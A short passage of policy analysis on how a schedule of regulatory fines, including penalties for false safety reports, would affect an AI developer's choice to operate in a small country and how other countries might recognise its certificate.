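The same schedule could drive the developer out of a small country. If it earned only $20 million there, it would expect to lose more to mistaken fines than it made. But hiding an adverse result would gain it only $20 million, so a $60 million fine for false reports would be enough to deter it. That would reduce the expected loss from mistaken fines to about $9 million, and the developer would stay. If larger countries accepted the small country's certificate, the developer would gain far more from a false report, and those countries would have to add fines of their own.
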